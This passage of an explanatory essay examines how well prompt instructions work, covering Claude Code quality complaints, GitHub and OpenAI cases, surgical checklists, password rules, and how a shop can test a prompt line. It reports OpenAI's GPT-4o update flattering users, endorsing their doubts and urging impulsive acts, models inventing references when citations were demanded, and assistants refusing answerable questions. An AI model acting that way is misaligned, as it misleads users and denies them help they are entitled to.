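VentureBeat's *Is Anthropic nerfing Claude* (2026), published three days before the limit came in, describes complaints of very uneven quality. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, had analysed 6,852 Claude Code sessions and argued that since February the model had been reasoning less and had begun editing code without first studying it. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, disputed the main conclusion. He said that one change cited in the analysis had only hidden the reasoning, but he also pointed to the lower default effort as a likely cause of what users saw. The postmortem supports part of Laurenzo's case, since two of the faults reduced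 the reasoning available to the model. It doesn't explain a decline that began in February, because all three faults came later.

A more popular complaint rested on much weaker evidence. BridgeMind announced that Opus 4.6 had lost 15 points on its hallucination test and said this proved Anthropic had downgraded the model. Paul Calcraft, an outside researcher, pointed out that the first run had six tasks and the second had 30. On the six tasks common to both, the score had fallen only from 87.6% to 85.4%.

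Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported another possible explanation, that people had grown used to a tool that once seemed magical and were noticing its flaws. Nobody could rule this out from the number of complaints, because satisfied users seldom post about ordinary work. Anthropic says it also had trouble at first distinguishing the reports from the usual variation in feedback, and that neither employees' own use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems.

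Willison (2026) concluded after the postmortem that the complaints had been "grounded in real problems", though the problems weren't in the models themselves. Anthropic thanked the users who had sent feedback or posted specific examples that it could reproduce. But many users had also been confident that Anthropic was secretly weakening the model to save computing power. The company denied this, and its investigation, which outsiders can't check, found other causes.

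InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reported a 3% drop in quality without mentioning that it appeared on only one evaluation. It also described a Reddit user who said that instructions to be brief were still in the prompt after the reversal. The user had written a small program to counter five faults in Claude's work and found that the results improved. InfoQ took this as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis, but the user had blamed several instructions and the model's training, and the phrases quoted weren't the two word limits. Because the program targeted five faults at once, one user's better results can't show which of them mattered.

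### The new controls, and a similar case at GitHub

Anthropic promised to do several things differently:

- run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt
- continue the ablations, to learn what each line does
- use new tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit
- add a waiting period, more evaluations and a gradual release for any change that might make the model less capable
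- have more employees use exactly the version that the public gets
- improve its automated code reviewer
- tell its own coding agents, in a CLAUDE.md file, to apply changes meant for one model only to that model

The broader evaluations address the length limit most directly, since a broader set exposed it. They will still miss any fault that none of them measures. A gradual release can catch some of those faults if someone compares the users who have the change with those who don't.

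GitHub's *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality* describes a fault that the company's tests missed but a trial with some of its users revealed. GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, can start specialised agents that work in parallel, and it had long instructions for doing so. The company had Copilot rewrite these instructions repeatedly until they were about half as long, and tested the behaviours it wanted to keep. But the rewriting also turned cautious advice about parallel work into a strict rule, so agents that could have worked at the same time waited for each other.

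GitHub stopped the experiment and wrote a test for the lost behaviour before changing the prompt again. It then replaced the strict rule with one sentence, "Independent agents can run in parallel; consider side effects." Both the new test and the old ones passed. The final version saved about 1,300 tokens per turn and lowered the cost of an hour's active use by 2.9%, with no measured loss of quality. GitHub also tried stricter file-handling instructions in its command-line agent, inspired by good results in its code-review product. They raised the cost, so GitHub didn't release them.

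### GPT-4o and the testers' doubts

Anthropic's employees apparently had no clear warning before the release on 16 April. A year earlier, OpenAI did have a clear warning before it released a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. This was an update to the model itself rather than a line in a prompt. It reached all ChatGPT users by 25 April 2025, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

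OpenAI published two accounts. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* appeared within days and attributed the fault to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, gives more detail and describes behaviour more serious than flattery, including endorsing users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models partly with reward signals, which are scores that make highly rated kinds of answer more common. For this update, it had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

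OpenAI's evaluations before release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the release process had no evaluation for it. The A/B test was misleading because it measured ratings, preferences and usage, all of which sycophancy can raise.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model before release, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Some were more concerned about the change in its tone and style, and the hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh the testers' impression against its favourable figures, and it released the model, which it later described as "the wrong call". The first account doesn't mention the testers' doubts. Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations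 and A/B tests override these checks.

The GPT-4o release is the strongest example in favour of taking testers' impressions seriously, because the testers had noticed something that no figure showed, even though they hadn't identified it. But the example is also famous because they turned out to be right. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in under a year, and it doesn't report how often testers had similar doubts about a version that caused no trouble. If they had doubts every time, those doubts would give little reason to stop a release.

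The testers' impressions would still have given OpenAI a reason to investigate, a much smaller step than cancelling an update. OpenAI could have asked the testers for the conversations that felt wrong, put similar questions to the old and new models, and counted how often each flattered the user. It has since added sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It has also committed to blocking releases based on such impressions, even when the A/B tests look good.

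OpenAI's first repair was to change ChatGPT's system prompt late on the Sunday after the release. OpenAI says this reduced much of the harm, but gives no figures. On Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours, so a quick change to the prompt made sense as a stopgap.

### Cutting the prompt by 80%

In July 2026, Willison interviewed Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team. Wu said that the team now ranks users' complaints and builds evaluations for them one by one. The complaints include Claude Code telling users to go to sleep, and finishing two of a task's five parts and then asking whether to continue. A code owner, a person responsible for that part of the product, must also approve each change to the system prompt. The kettle shop has no code owner, though an owner's approval can't replace a test.

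The team had cut the system prompt by 80% for its most advanced models. It no longer recommends giving those models many examples, because the models' own ideas were more varied than the examples. Willison was surprised, since giving examples had been one of his main tips. The team also tries to supply background information instead of listing things not to do.

Wu's reason for softening some rules also applies to other products. The old prompt told Claude to always verify changes to a program's user interface. This was right about 90% of the time, but a user who wants one word replaced may not want a full check, and the model receives the instruction anyway.

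An independent capture in Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting* shows that the size of the cut depends on the model and settings. The prompt for Opus 4.8 shrank from 2,686 words to 830 (69%) with Claude's memory feature on and to 514 (81%) with it off. Smaller models such as Haiku 4.5 still received their full 2,094-word prompt.

Shihipar's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (Anthropic, 2026) reports "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations", the only published measurement behind the change, but gives no scores, test names or number of tasks. In April, Anthropic had also found no regressions before it released the length limit. Its tests should be broader now, but when Willison asked whether the team could be sure that a prompt change improved the product, Wu replied, "We don't have complete confidence".

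Even if the cut caused no loss, that supports only the cut as a whole. It doesn't show that examples do harm, or that a prohibition works worse than an explanation. In the study of coding rules described in the previous section, Zhang and colleagues found that prohibitions were the only rules that helped when tested individually. Both findings could be true of different models or tasks, but only Zhang and colleagues tested the rules separately.

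In its post, Anthropic calls the older practices "myths". But in the conference talk *Field Guide to Fable*, Shihipar (2026) said that telling the model what not to do had been "really necessary for the previous models". If so, the old advice was correct but went out of date, and the new advice could too.

OpenAI makes a similar recommendation in *Using GPT-5.6*, which reports that shorter system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of OpenAI's own coding tests, and cut costs by 33–67%. The guide warns that results will vary, and advises developers to remove one group of instructions at a time and repeat the same evaluations. It also says that "Be concise" can make this model's answers too brief, a milder form of the problem with Anthropic's limit. OpenAI's later guide for GPT-6, *Model guidance*, also offers suggested prompts as a starting point for developers to evaluate.

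One outside company, Upsun, did run a test. Its *Prompts are the new legacy code* describes how it followed Shihipar's advice and cut about 80% of its code-review agent's prompt, along with all four smaller agents under it. On Opus 5, quality stayed the same, the cost of a review fell by more than half, and reviews took about 25% less time. Since Upsun made both changes at once, the totals don't show how much of the saving came from the shorter prompt.

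### The new advice as a tip

Others reported the finding less carefully. Enterprise DNA, a consultancy, told its readers that Anthropic had "just proved you can throw away most of your system prompt". It named the models correctly but advised readers to cut their own prompts, which Anthropic hadn't tested. The AI Corner's *Anthropic Deleted 80% of Claude Code's Prompt. It Got Smarter* presented the lack of a measurable loss as a gain. That stronger claim may come from Cherny, who spoke about the cut at an event in late July, but Anthropic's post doesn't support it.

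The advice is also part of the product now. *Claude Code now audits your instructions for old prompting habits* (Vonk, 2026) reports that a September version added a command that searches a user's instruction files for wording meant for older models. The release notes didn't explain how the command identifies such wording. The search could find a forgotten, useless line, but it can't determine whether a given line still prevents errors in the user's project.

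Vonk (2026) reports in *Delete your CLAUDE.md every six months* that Cherny himself advised deleting the files every six months to see what happens. Vonk had never removed a line from two files totalling just over 5,100 words. As Vonk describes the method, users work without the old instructions and restore a line only when the model repeatedly makes the same mistake. This works well for faults that are frequent and easy to see.

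Removing a line from a prompt to see whether it is needed works badly when the line prevents a rare failure. Suppose a line stops an agent from deleting a file it should keep, which would otherwise happen once in 200 tasks. If a team removes the line and watches the next 100 tasks, the chance that it sees no such deletion is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. If the team restores the line only after seeing two or more deletions, the chance that it does so is about 9%. Anthropic says that it originally wrote strong rules to prevent such accidents, including deleted files, and that its newer models can do without many of them, but a team can't confirm that for its own project by watching 100 ordinary tasks.

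## Surgical checklists and password rules

Organisations adopted easy-to-adopt rules to prevent rare failures long before anyone wrote prompts. Surgical checklists and password rules spread around the world, and researchers have since measured some of their effects.

### The eight-hospital study

The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. A surgical team goes through its 19 items aloud at three points: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating room. Some items are simple checks, such as whether the patient has an allergy. Others make people talk to each other, such as when everyone gives their name and role or the surgeon says how much blood the patient may lose.

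Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals, from a large university centre in Seattle to a rural district hospital in Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The complication rate fell from 11.0% to 7.0%, and the in-hospital death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%.

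Complications fell at every hospital, but the drop was statistically significant at only three. The study had no comparison hospitals without the checklist, so other changes during those months could have contributed. The researchers thought this unlikely because the study lasted less than a year. They also considered the Hawthorne effect, in which people do better because they know someone is watching, and found it hard to rule out. Having a researcher in the room made no difference to the result, but every team knew about the project.

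The study also recorded whether staff took six particular safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time and counting sponges. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34.2% to 56.7%, but this doesn't seem to explain the improvement at every hospital. At one of the three hospitals with a significant drop in complications, the rate fell from 11.6% to 7.0%, although the share of patients who received all six steps barely changed, from 94.1% to 94.2%. Better communication might account for that drop, and so might chance or some other change at the hospital. At another of the three, complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5%, mostly because there were fewer wound infections. Staff there gave antibiotics properly to 30% of patients before the checklist and 96% after it, so better use of antibiotics is a likely cause.

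Haynes and colleagues called the improvement "substantial and robust" but said its mechanism was less clear. Governments adopted checklists without waiting for an explanation. The Harvard Gazette's *Surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one third* (2009) reports that four countries already had nationwide programmes when the study came out in January 2009. In the same article, Atul Gawande, the study's senior author, said that "no time" should be wasted in introducing such checklists. *WHO Surgical Checklist and Its Practical Application in Plastic Surgery* notes that hospitals in England and Wales had until February 2010 to adopt the checklist.

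### Ontario's null result

From July 2010, Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) used this as a natural experiment in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*. They compared 109,341 operations from before each hospital adopted a checklist with 106,370 from afterwards, at 101 hospitals. Thirty-seven of the hospitals had started in April 2010.

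After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. The estimated odds of death after adoption were 0.91 times those before, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.80 to 1.03. This interval rules out a reduction close to the near-halving in the eight hospitals, but not a small benefit. A drop of 0.06 percentage points, if real, would mean 60 fewer deaths per 100,000 operations.

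The results for individual hospitals show how easily a local success story can arise. After adopting a checklist, six hospitals had significantly fewer complications and three had significantly more. With 101 hospitals and the usual 5% threshold, chance would produce about two or three in each direction. Any of the six could have published an honest report that its checklist worked. Urbach and colleagues point out that such reports are more likely to be published than negative ones. Similarly, users tend to post about prompts that seemed to work.

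Supporters of the checklist objected strongly. In a Longwoods article, critics including two who had led the Toronto site of the eight-hospital study disputed the method used by Urbach and colleagues and feared that publishing the results might harm patients. These critics had an obvious stake, but some of their criticism is fair. Urbach and colleagues took complications from administrative records, which miss some that a trained observer would find. About 61% of the operations were day surgery, where deaths are rare. But deaths are much harder to miscount than complications, and surgical results tend to improve over time with or without a checklist, which should have made the checklist look better than it was.

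### The Norwegian trial

Neither study had assigned the checklist at random. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, by Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, reports a trial from 2009 and 2010 that came closer. It used a stepped-wedge design, in which every group eventually gets the treatment but in a random order. The groups were five surgical specialties in two Norwegian hospitals, which started using the checklist three to four weeks apart. If surgery in general had been getting safer during those months, the specialties still waiting for the checklist should have improved as well.

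| Study | Complications before | Complications after | Deaths before | Deaths after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals | 11.0% | 7.0% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Ontario | 3.86% | 3.82% | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Norway | 19.9% | 12.4% | 1.6% | 1.0% |

The three studies defined complications differently, so only the changes within a row are very informative. In the Norwegian study, the drop in complications was large and statistically significant, but the drop in deaths was not significant.

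The complication rate after the change is lower in the paper's summary (11.5%) than in the table (12.4%) because the summary counts only the 2,263 operations in which the team completed all three parts of the checklist. The table's rate covers all 3,083 operations after the start date and is the fairer figure, since teams may skip a checklist when an operation is already going badly. The two rates imply that the 820 operations with an incomplete or missing checklist had a complication rate of about 15%, which is also well below the 19.9% before the change. A partly completed checklist may help too, or something other than the checklist may have improved.

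Orthopaedic operations rose from 33% of the trial's total before the checklist to 55% after it. Haugen and colleagues adjusted for this change and for the patients' health, and the benefit remained. But they didn't estimate how similar outcomes were within each specialty, and they randomized the order of only five specialties, so the result is probably less certain than its p-value suggests. The trial is still better evidence than a plain before-and-after comparison.

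de Jager, McKenna and colleagues (2016), in *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, reviewed 25 studies of the WHO checklist, including these three. Complications fell significantly in ten of the 20 studies that measured them and rose in one. Deaths fell in four of 18 and rose in one. Only four of the 25 studies compared patients with a group treated without the intervention over the same period. The other randomised trial, with 700 patients at an Indian hospital, found fewer deaths with the checklist (5.7% against 10%) but no significant difference in the overall complication rate, which is an odd combination if the checklist prevents deaths by preventing complications.

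Benefits appeared more often in poorer countries, perhaps because hospitals in richer ones already did much of what is on the checklist. de Jager and colleagues concluded that the checklist may have some benefit, but that general improvement over time and selective publication could explain many of the good results. Later evidence from Scotland is more encouraging. According to *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, deaths after surgery there fell by 36.6% in relative terms, with no such improvement among patients who had no surgery. But the checklist was one part of a national safety programme, so its own contribution is unknown.

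### What the record says and what the camera saw

One explanation for Ontario's result is that teams didn't really use the checklist. But hospitals reported using it almost every time, at a rate of 92% for April to June 2010 and at least 98% after that. Cambridge Memorial Hospital's *Surgical Safety Checklist (SSCL) Archives* (2023) records a completed checklist for all 7,548 operations in 2016. Ross Memorial Hospital, also in Ontario, reported between 99.8% and 100% from 2016 to 2019, and counts an operation only if the team dealt with every necessary item in all three phases. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* reports that Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, doubted such figures in an editorial on the Ontario study.

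Hospital records can overstate how much of a surgical checklist teams complete. The Danish study *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared video of 45 gynaecological operations with the patients' electronic records. The hospital's version of the checklist had 28 items, which a nurse ticked off on a screen. According to the records, teams completed 89% of the items, but the video showed that they completed 47%. The final phase was recorded in 93% of operations but took place in only 80%.

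The researchers counted an item only if someone said it aloud at the right time, so a nurse who silently checked a patient's wristband got no credit. This makes the gap look somewhat larger than the difference in actual care. But the staff had agreed to be filmed and may have been more careful than usual. In the best of the 45 operations, the team covered 72% of the items, so none of the operations would have passed by Ross Memorial's definition.

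In a project for the US health agency AHRQ, observers similarly found that teams completed at least 80% of the checklist items in only about half of operations (AHRQ, 2024). Hospitals in Colorado called the checklist standard practice, but a statewide survey found its use inconsistent (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015, *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*).

A surgical team may read every checklist item aloud without anyone listening. In a study of children's surgery, surgeons deliberately made mistakes while reading out the checks before the first cut. Patient Safety Learning's *Timeout procedure in paediatric surgery* (2021) reports that the teams missed almost half of these mistakes. A rule that measures only whether the check took place would have counted all of these operations as successes.

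Poor use is therefore a plausible reason for the null result in Ontario, but the published figures can't confirm it. Researchers would need to compare hospitals that used the checklist well with those that used it badly, and the figures don't separate the two groups when nearly every hospital reports 99% or 100%.

Comparing individual operations within a hospital doesn't solve the problem. Urbach and colleagues describe a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed the checklist in 39% of operations. Compared with the period before the checklist was introduced, the odds of death were 77% lower for patients whose teams completed it and 57% higher for patients whose teams didn't use it at all. Teams probably skipped it most often in emergencies, when the patient was already in danger. Skipping it can hardly explain the higher odds, since nobody had used the checklist in the earlier period either.

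### Training, teamwork and the Michigan programme

Another explanation is that the checklist works mainly through the training that comes with it. In one American study that de Jager and colleagues reviewed, complications fell from about 24% to 15.9% after three sessions of team training, and to 8.2% once the checklist was added. A hospital that introduced both together would have credited the checklist with the whole drop. Some of the checklist's developers later built a twelve-part programme for hospitals in South Carolina. In *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*, they describe results across whole populations as uneven and say that surgical teams have to change their behaviour for the checklist to work.

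In Ontario, 97 of the 101 hospitals used an educational programme or other special measure, but the province required no formal team training. The Norwegian trial also used lectures and information materials, and complications fell, but a parallel survey didn't find the improvement in safety culture that the researchers had expected. So training may matter a great deal, but the best trial doesn't support the idea that checklists save patients by changing the culture.

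The same question arose over a well-known programme in intensive care, which Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006) describe in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*. They worked with more than 100 intensive care units, mostly in Michigan, to prevent infections from central lines, the tubes that carry drugs into a large vein. Their checklist had five steps, including washing hands and cleaning the skin with a particular disinfectant. The average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use, figures also quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?*

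The checklist was only one part of the programme. Units kept the supplies together on a cart, staff could stop a doctor who skipped a step, and each unit regularly received its own infection figures. This feedback differed greatly from Ontario's, where the ministry published how often teams used the checklist but not what happened to their patients afterwards. In *Reality Check for Checklists* (2009), Bosk, Dixon-Woods and colleagues, including Pronovost, objected to the popular account that a simple list had produced the programme's results.

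England then repeated the programme in nearly all its intensive care units. In *Matching Michigan* (2013), Bion, Richardson and colleagues report that infections in adult units fell from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 catheter days. But the units joined in stages, and infections were already falling before staff had their training. The decline didn't speed up afterwards. The researchers concluded that it was probably part of a wider improvement in the country's hospitals. A comparison of only the first and last figures would have made the programme look as successful as Michigan's.

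*Effect of a Quality Improvement Intervention With Daily Round Checklists, Goal Setting, and Clinician Prompting* (2016) reports the largest randomised test, which took place in Brazil. Half of 118 intensive care units used a daily checklist, set goals for each patient and had someone remind doctors of what remained undone. The other half continued as usual. In-hospital deaths were 32.9% with the programme and 34.8% without it, and after adjustment there was no clear difference (odds ratio 1.02, with a 95% range from 0.82 to 1.26). The range is wide enough to include a worthwhile benefit or a real harm. Staff in the checklist units did change their practice, for example by using gentler ventilator settings and less heavy sedation, so a hospital that measured only staff behaviour would have called the programme a success.

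### How a guess became a password rule

Password rules began with far less evidence. In 2003, William Burr, an engineer at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), wrote guidance on how government systems should check who is logging in. Its Appendix A estimated how hard a password is to guess in bits of entropy. Each extra bit doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs. In a password chosen by its user, the first character counted for 4 bits, each of the next seven for 2, and each of the following twelve for 1.5. Requiring both capital letters and characters other than letters added 6 bits.

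By this formula, "password" has 4 + 7 × 2 = 18 bits. "Password1!" obeys the rule and has two more characters, so it gets 18 + 2 × 1.5 + 6 = 27 bits. The formula therefore rates it 2⁹, or 512, times as hard to guess. But people put the capital at the start and the digit and exclamation mark at the end, and an attacker who knows this will try "Password1!" almost immediately.

Appendix A was more cautious than the rules based on it. It assumed that people would put capitals and symbols in predictable places, described the benefit as modest, and gave separate credit for rejecting common passwords, a check that would have caught "Password1!". It also noted that there was little data on the passwords people choose. Burr told The Wall Street Journal in 2017, "Much of what I did I now regret," and described asking NIST's administrators for real passwords to study and being refused. With a deadline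 approaching, Burr relied partly on a paper from the 1980s.

Researchers got the data to test NIST's estimate when criminals stole and published millions of passwords. Weir, Aggarwal and colleagues ran cracking programs against such lists for *Testing Metrics for Password Creation Policies by Attacking Large Sets of Revealed Passwords* (2010), and found that the estimate was not a valid measure of how well passwords resist an attack. By then, organisations everywhere had spent years rejecting passwords that lacked a capital or a digit.

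### Passwords that expire

Many of the same organisations made people change their passwords every few months. This custom is older, and it did start from an argument. A guideline from the US Department of Defense gave the formula in 1985:

P = L × R ÷ S

Here P is the probability that an attacker guesses the password while it is in use, L is how long it stays in use, R is how many guesses the attacker can make in a given time, and S is the number of possible passwords. Halving the lifetime halves the risk, but adding one random lower-case letter to the password divides the risk by 26, so expiry is a weak measure even by this formula. The formula also assumes that passwords are random and that each new one is unrelated to the old one.

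People often choose a new password by slightly altering the old one. In *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010) studied more than 7,700 old accounts at the University of North Carolina, where users had to change their passwords every three months. The researchers had earlier passwords for each account and wrote a program to try likely alterations, such as a higher number at the end or a different capital letter. For 17% of the accounts, the program needed no more than five guesses on average, few enough to try on a live login page. With unlimited guesses, which an attacker with a stolen password file would have, it found at least 41% of the new passwords within seconds.

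The test covers the case in which expiry should help most, when an attacker already has the old password. Expiry still gave some protection, since five guesses weren't enough for the other 83% of accounts. The accounts came from one university, and the researchers could include only those whose earlier passwords they had cracked, which were probably weaker than average. But they concluded that expiry was much less effective than its supporters assumed. It also wasted time and led to forgotten passwords, and nobody had weighed these drawbacks against the benefit.

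NIST reversed its advice in 2017. Under its new guidelines, systems should not require particular types of characters or regular password changes, and should reject passwords known from earlier leaks. Systems still had to require a change if there was evidence that someone had stolen the password. The 2025 revision changed "should not" to "shall not", prohibiting these requirements for anyone who has to comply, and set a minimum of 15 characters where the password is the only protection.

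Many login pages still enforce the old rules. Version 4 of the payment card industry's security standard, published in 2022, requires passwords to contain both letters and digits. When a password is the only safeguard, the standard also requires it to be changed every 90 days, unless the company continuously checks the account for signs of risk. A shop that takes card payments may therefore have to follow a practice that NIST now forbids.

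### The resemblance to prompt instructions

In all these cases, checking whether people follow the rule is much easier than checking whether it helps. A manager can count ticked boxes in a hospital's records, and a login page can reject a password without a digit. The kettle shop's head office can search every assistant's prompt for the line "State only facts you are sure of" and report 100% compliance. None of these checks shows whether fewer patients fell ill, fewer accounts were broken into or fewer customers got a false answer. Similarly, the coding agents followed their context files closely but did not solve a significantly larger share of their tasks.

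Publishing a figure that is easy to measure also gives people a reason to improve it directly. The Danish nurses may have ticked items out of habit or because the screen prompted them to, but a public target would have given them another reason to do so. Password users met the requirement with as little effort as possible. Models can do something similar even without an incentive to satisfy an inspector. When Naboulsi demanded two citations, models supplied more references and also invented more of them.

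The rules look easy because most of the burden falls on people other than those who impose them. An administrator can switch on password expiry in a minute, but thousands of employees then spend years thinking of new passwords. The surgical checklist is quick to carry out, and in the Danish operations the checks before the first cut took about 40 seconds. Its possible harm is harder to see, because de Jager and colleagues warn that staff who believe the checklist protects the patient may look less carefully themselves. A shop can add an instruction to abstain with almost no effort, but customers lose out whenever the assistant refuses a question it could have answered.

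The text of a rule is easier to copy than whatever made it work. Of the 92 Ontario hospitals that sent Urbach and colleagues their checklist, 79 used the same national version. Copying a tested document is reasonable, but a hospital could download the checklist far more easily than it could reproduce the local leadership and researcher visits that the eight hospitals had. People also copied password rules without the caveats in Appendix A, and the deep-breath sentence without the name of its model.

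Rules also outlast their reasons, and this may be a bigger problem for prompts. NIST took 14 years to withdraw its password advice, but people's habits hardly changed in that time, whereas the behaviour that a prompt instruction corrects can disappear with the next model, within months. An administrator who ends password expiry will get the blame for the next break-in, whatever its cause, and an employee who deletes a prompt's line about accuracy risks being blamed in the same way for the next error.

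### Where the comparison fails

The surgical checklist was tested before most of the world adopted it. Its developers measured complications and deaths in more than 7,600 patients. Harvard School of Public Health's *Hospital sites demonstrate surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications* called for any further medical checklists to be "carefully tested in the real world". Several items, such as giving antibiotics before the first cut, also had good evidence of their own. The dispute since then has been about how large the benefit is, where it appears and what causes it. Few instructions in commercial prompts have even one published before-and-after study, so the early history of the password rules is the closer parallel.

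A hospital can reasonably keep the surgical checklist despite the uncertainty about its benefit, because the randomised trials lean in its favour, it takes only a few minutes, and a missed allergy can kill. Caution is a poor reason to keep an untested line in a prompt, because the shop can test what the line does.

Surgeons can't operate on the same patient twice, once with the checklist and once without. The Norwegian researchers therefore had to compare different patients, follow more than 5,000 operations over ten months and adjust for whatever else had changed. Random assignment within a hospital was also difficult, because staff who have learned to use the checklist in one operation can't forget it in the next. In countries where the checklist is national policy, withholding it for a trial may no longer be possible. The shop, however, can run a paired comparison of its new prompt line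 in an afternoon, and the model carries nothing over between runs unless the shop has given it a memory. Customers don't see the test answers, so they aren't affected if the line is harmful.

Testing a password rule falls somewhere in between. Researchers can pay volunteers to make up passwords under different rules, but most of what they know about how people choose real ones comes from stolen lists and old accounts. Attackers also adapt, so adding an exclamation mark stops helping once they know that everyone does it. Most customers who ask about a guarantee aren't trying to defeat the shop's instruction, so a result from last week's questions should still hold for next week's, at least until the shop changes the model.

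A surgical checklist also gives a junior nurse an accepted moment to tell a senior surgeon that something is wrong, and some of its benefit may come from that. A line in a prompt gives nobody in the shop a reason to speak up, and it may discourage employees from reporting strange answers if they assume the prompt already deals with them.

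## How an organisation can test a prompt instruction

The kettle shop can test the line "State only facts you are sure of" with a paired comparison. Much of the work comes before the first run, when the shop decides what to count and which questions to ask.

### Deciding what to measure

An employee first writes down the failure that the instruction should reduce, in terms specific enough to count, such as "the assistant gives a false guarantee term, delivery charge or product feature" rather than "the assistant is unreliable". The employee also notes how large a reduction would justify keeping the instruction and how many extra refusals the shop would accept. Writing these down before the test, which researchers call preregistration, stops people from searching the results for whichever figure looks good. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International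 Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, treats preregistration as best practice.

The questions should resemble the ones customers ask, so the best source is the assistant's own logs, with personal details removed. The list also needs questions that the shop's pages can't answer, such as the guarantee on a discontinued model, and questions with a false assumption, such as how to clean a filter that the kettle doesn't have. These show whether the line stops the assistant from inventing answers, while the ordinary questions show whether it also makes the assistant refuse things it could have answered. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) suggests 100 examples as a practical minimum for a new product, and more where errors would do more harm.

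An assistant tends to get six wordings of one question all right or all wrong, so they don't count as six separate questions. Kaplan (2026) used six paraphrases of most questions in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, and therefore treated each question, not each paraphrase, as one observation.

If the employee tries ten wordings of the line and keeps the one with the best score, that score is partly luck, so the chosen wording needs a final test on questions that weren't used to select it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls failing to separate the two sets of questions one of the most common and consequential mistakes, and suggests keeping 20–30% of the questions for the final test. With 400 questions, the final test would have about 100, which is too few to detect a modest improvement. A shop with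 few questions may do better to choose one wording in advance and test it on all of them.

The shop also has to settle its scoring rule before anyone sees an answer. It might mark each answer as right, wrong or a needless refusal, and mark a refusal as right when the shop's pages don't contain the answer. It needs a rule for awkward cases too, such as "two years, but please check the leaflet" when the true term is three.

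### Running the comparison

The organisation gives the assistant each question twice, once with the old prompt and once with the new one. The model version, temperature, retrieved pages and all other settings stay the same, and they should match what customers get. A shop that tests its assistant with reasoning on and then turns it off to save money can't rely on the test, because that setting can change how a model behaves. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on varying mixtures of good and harmful medical advice. With reasoning on, the model's answers hardly changed until 90% of the advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, they got steadily worse as the harmful share grew.

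A third run replaces the new line with a neutral sentence of the same length, such as "Our shop has a blue front door". This checks for the effect found in Zhang and colleagues' study of coding rules, where random rules helped as much as expert-chosen ones. If the sentence about the door reduces errors as much as the line about facts, the line's meaning probably isn't what helped. The shop could still keep the line, but it would have less reason to expect the same benefit from the next model. Any one neutral sentence might have an odd effect, so it is better to test two or three in separate runs.

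It also helps to run the old prompt twice on the same model. Kaplan calls this a null test. Any difference between the two sets of answers is noise. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* shows that a single run can be misleading. In it, Stephanie Jarmak compares two set-ups of a coding agent on five tasks, with scores between 0 and 1. After a single run of each, one set-up led by 0.054 overall because it scored 0.3 higher on one task. After three runs of each, the overall lead shrank to 0.0035 and the lead on that task disappeared.

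### Scoring the answers

The person who scores the answers shouldn't know which prompt produced them. An employee who wrote the new line may well score ambiguous answers in its favour. Shuffling the answers and hiding the prompt's name takes a few minutes, but the scorer may still recognise answers produced with the new line if, for instance, it makes the assistant start them with "I'm not certain, but".

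If there are more than a few hundred answers, the shop will probably want a program or another language model to score them. Someone should then score a sample by hand and compare the results. In Fadurudeen's weather study, it was only possible to tell how much the automatic search had missed by reading the answers.

Kaplan argues that an imperfect judge can still be used to compare prompts, because a bias that affects both sets of answers equally cancels out. But the instruction being tested can make the bias affect one set more than the other. If the judge is lenient towards cautious wording, and the new instruction makes wrong answers sound more cautious, the judge will find fewer errors even if there are just as many. The hand-scored sample should therefore include answers from both prompts.

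### Releasing the line and testing it again

If the line does well, the shop can use it for a random tenth of its customers and compare them with the rest. This comparison includes questions that nobody put on the list, and it can also cover phone calls, complaints and mistaken guarantee claims. Commey recommends both kinds of test because those before release catch known failures and monitoring afterwards can reveal new ones.

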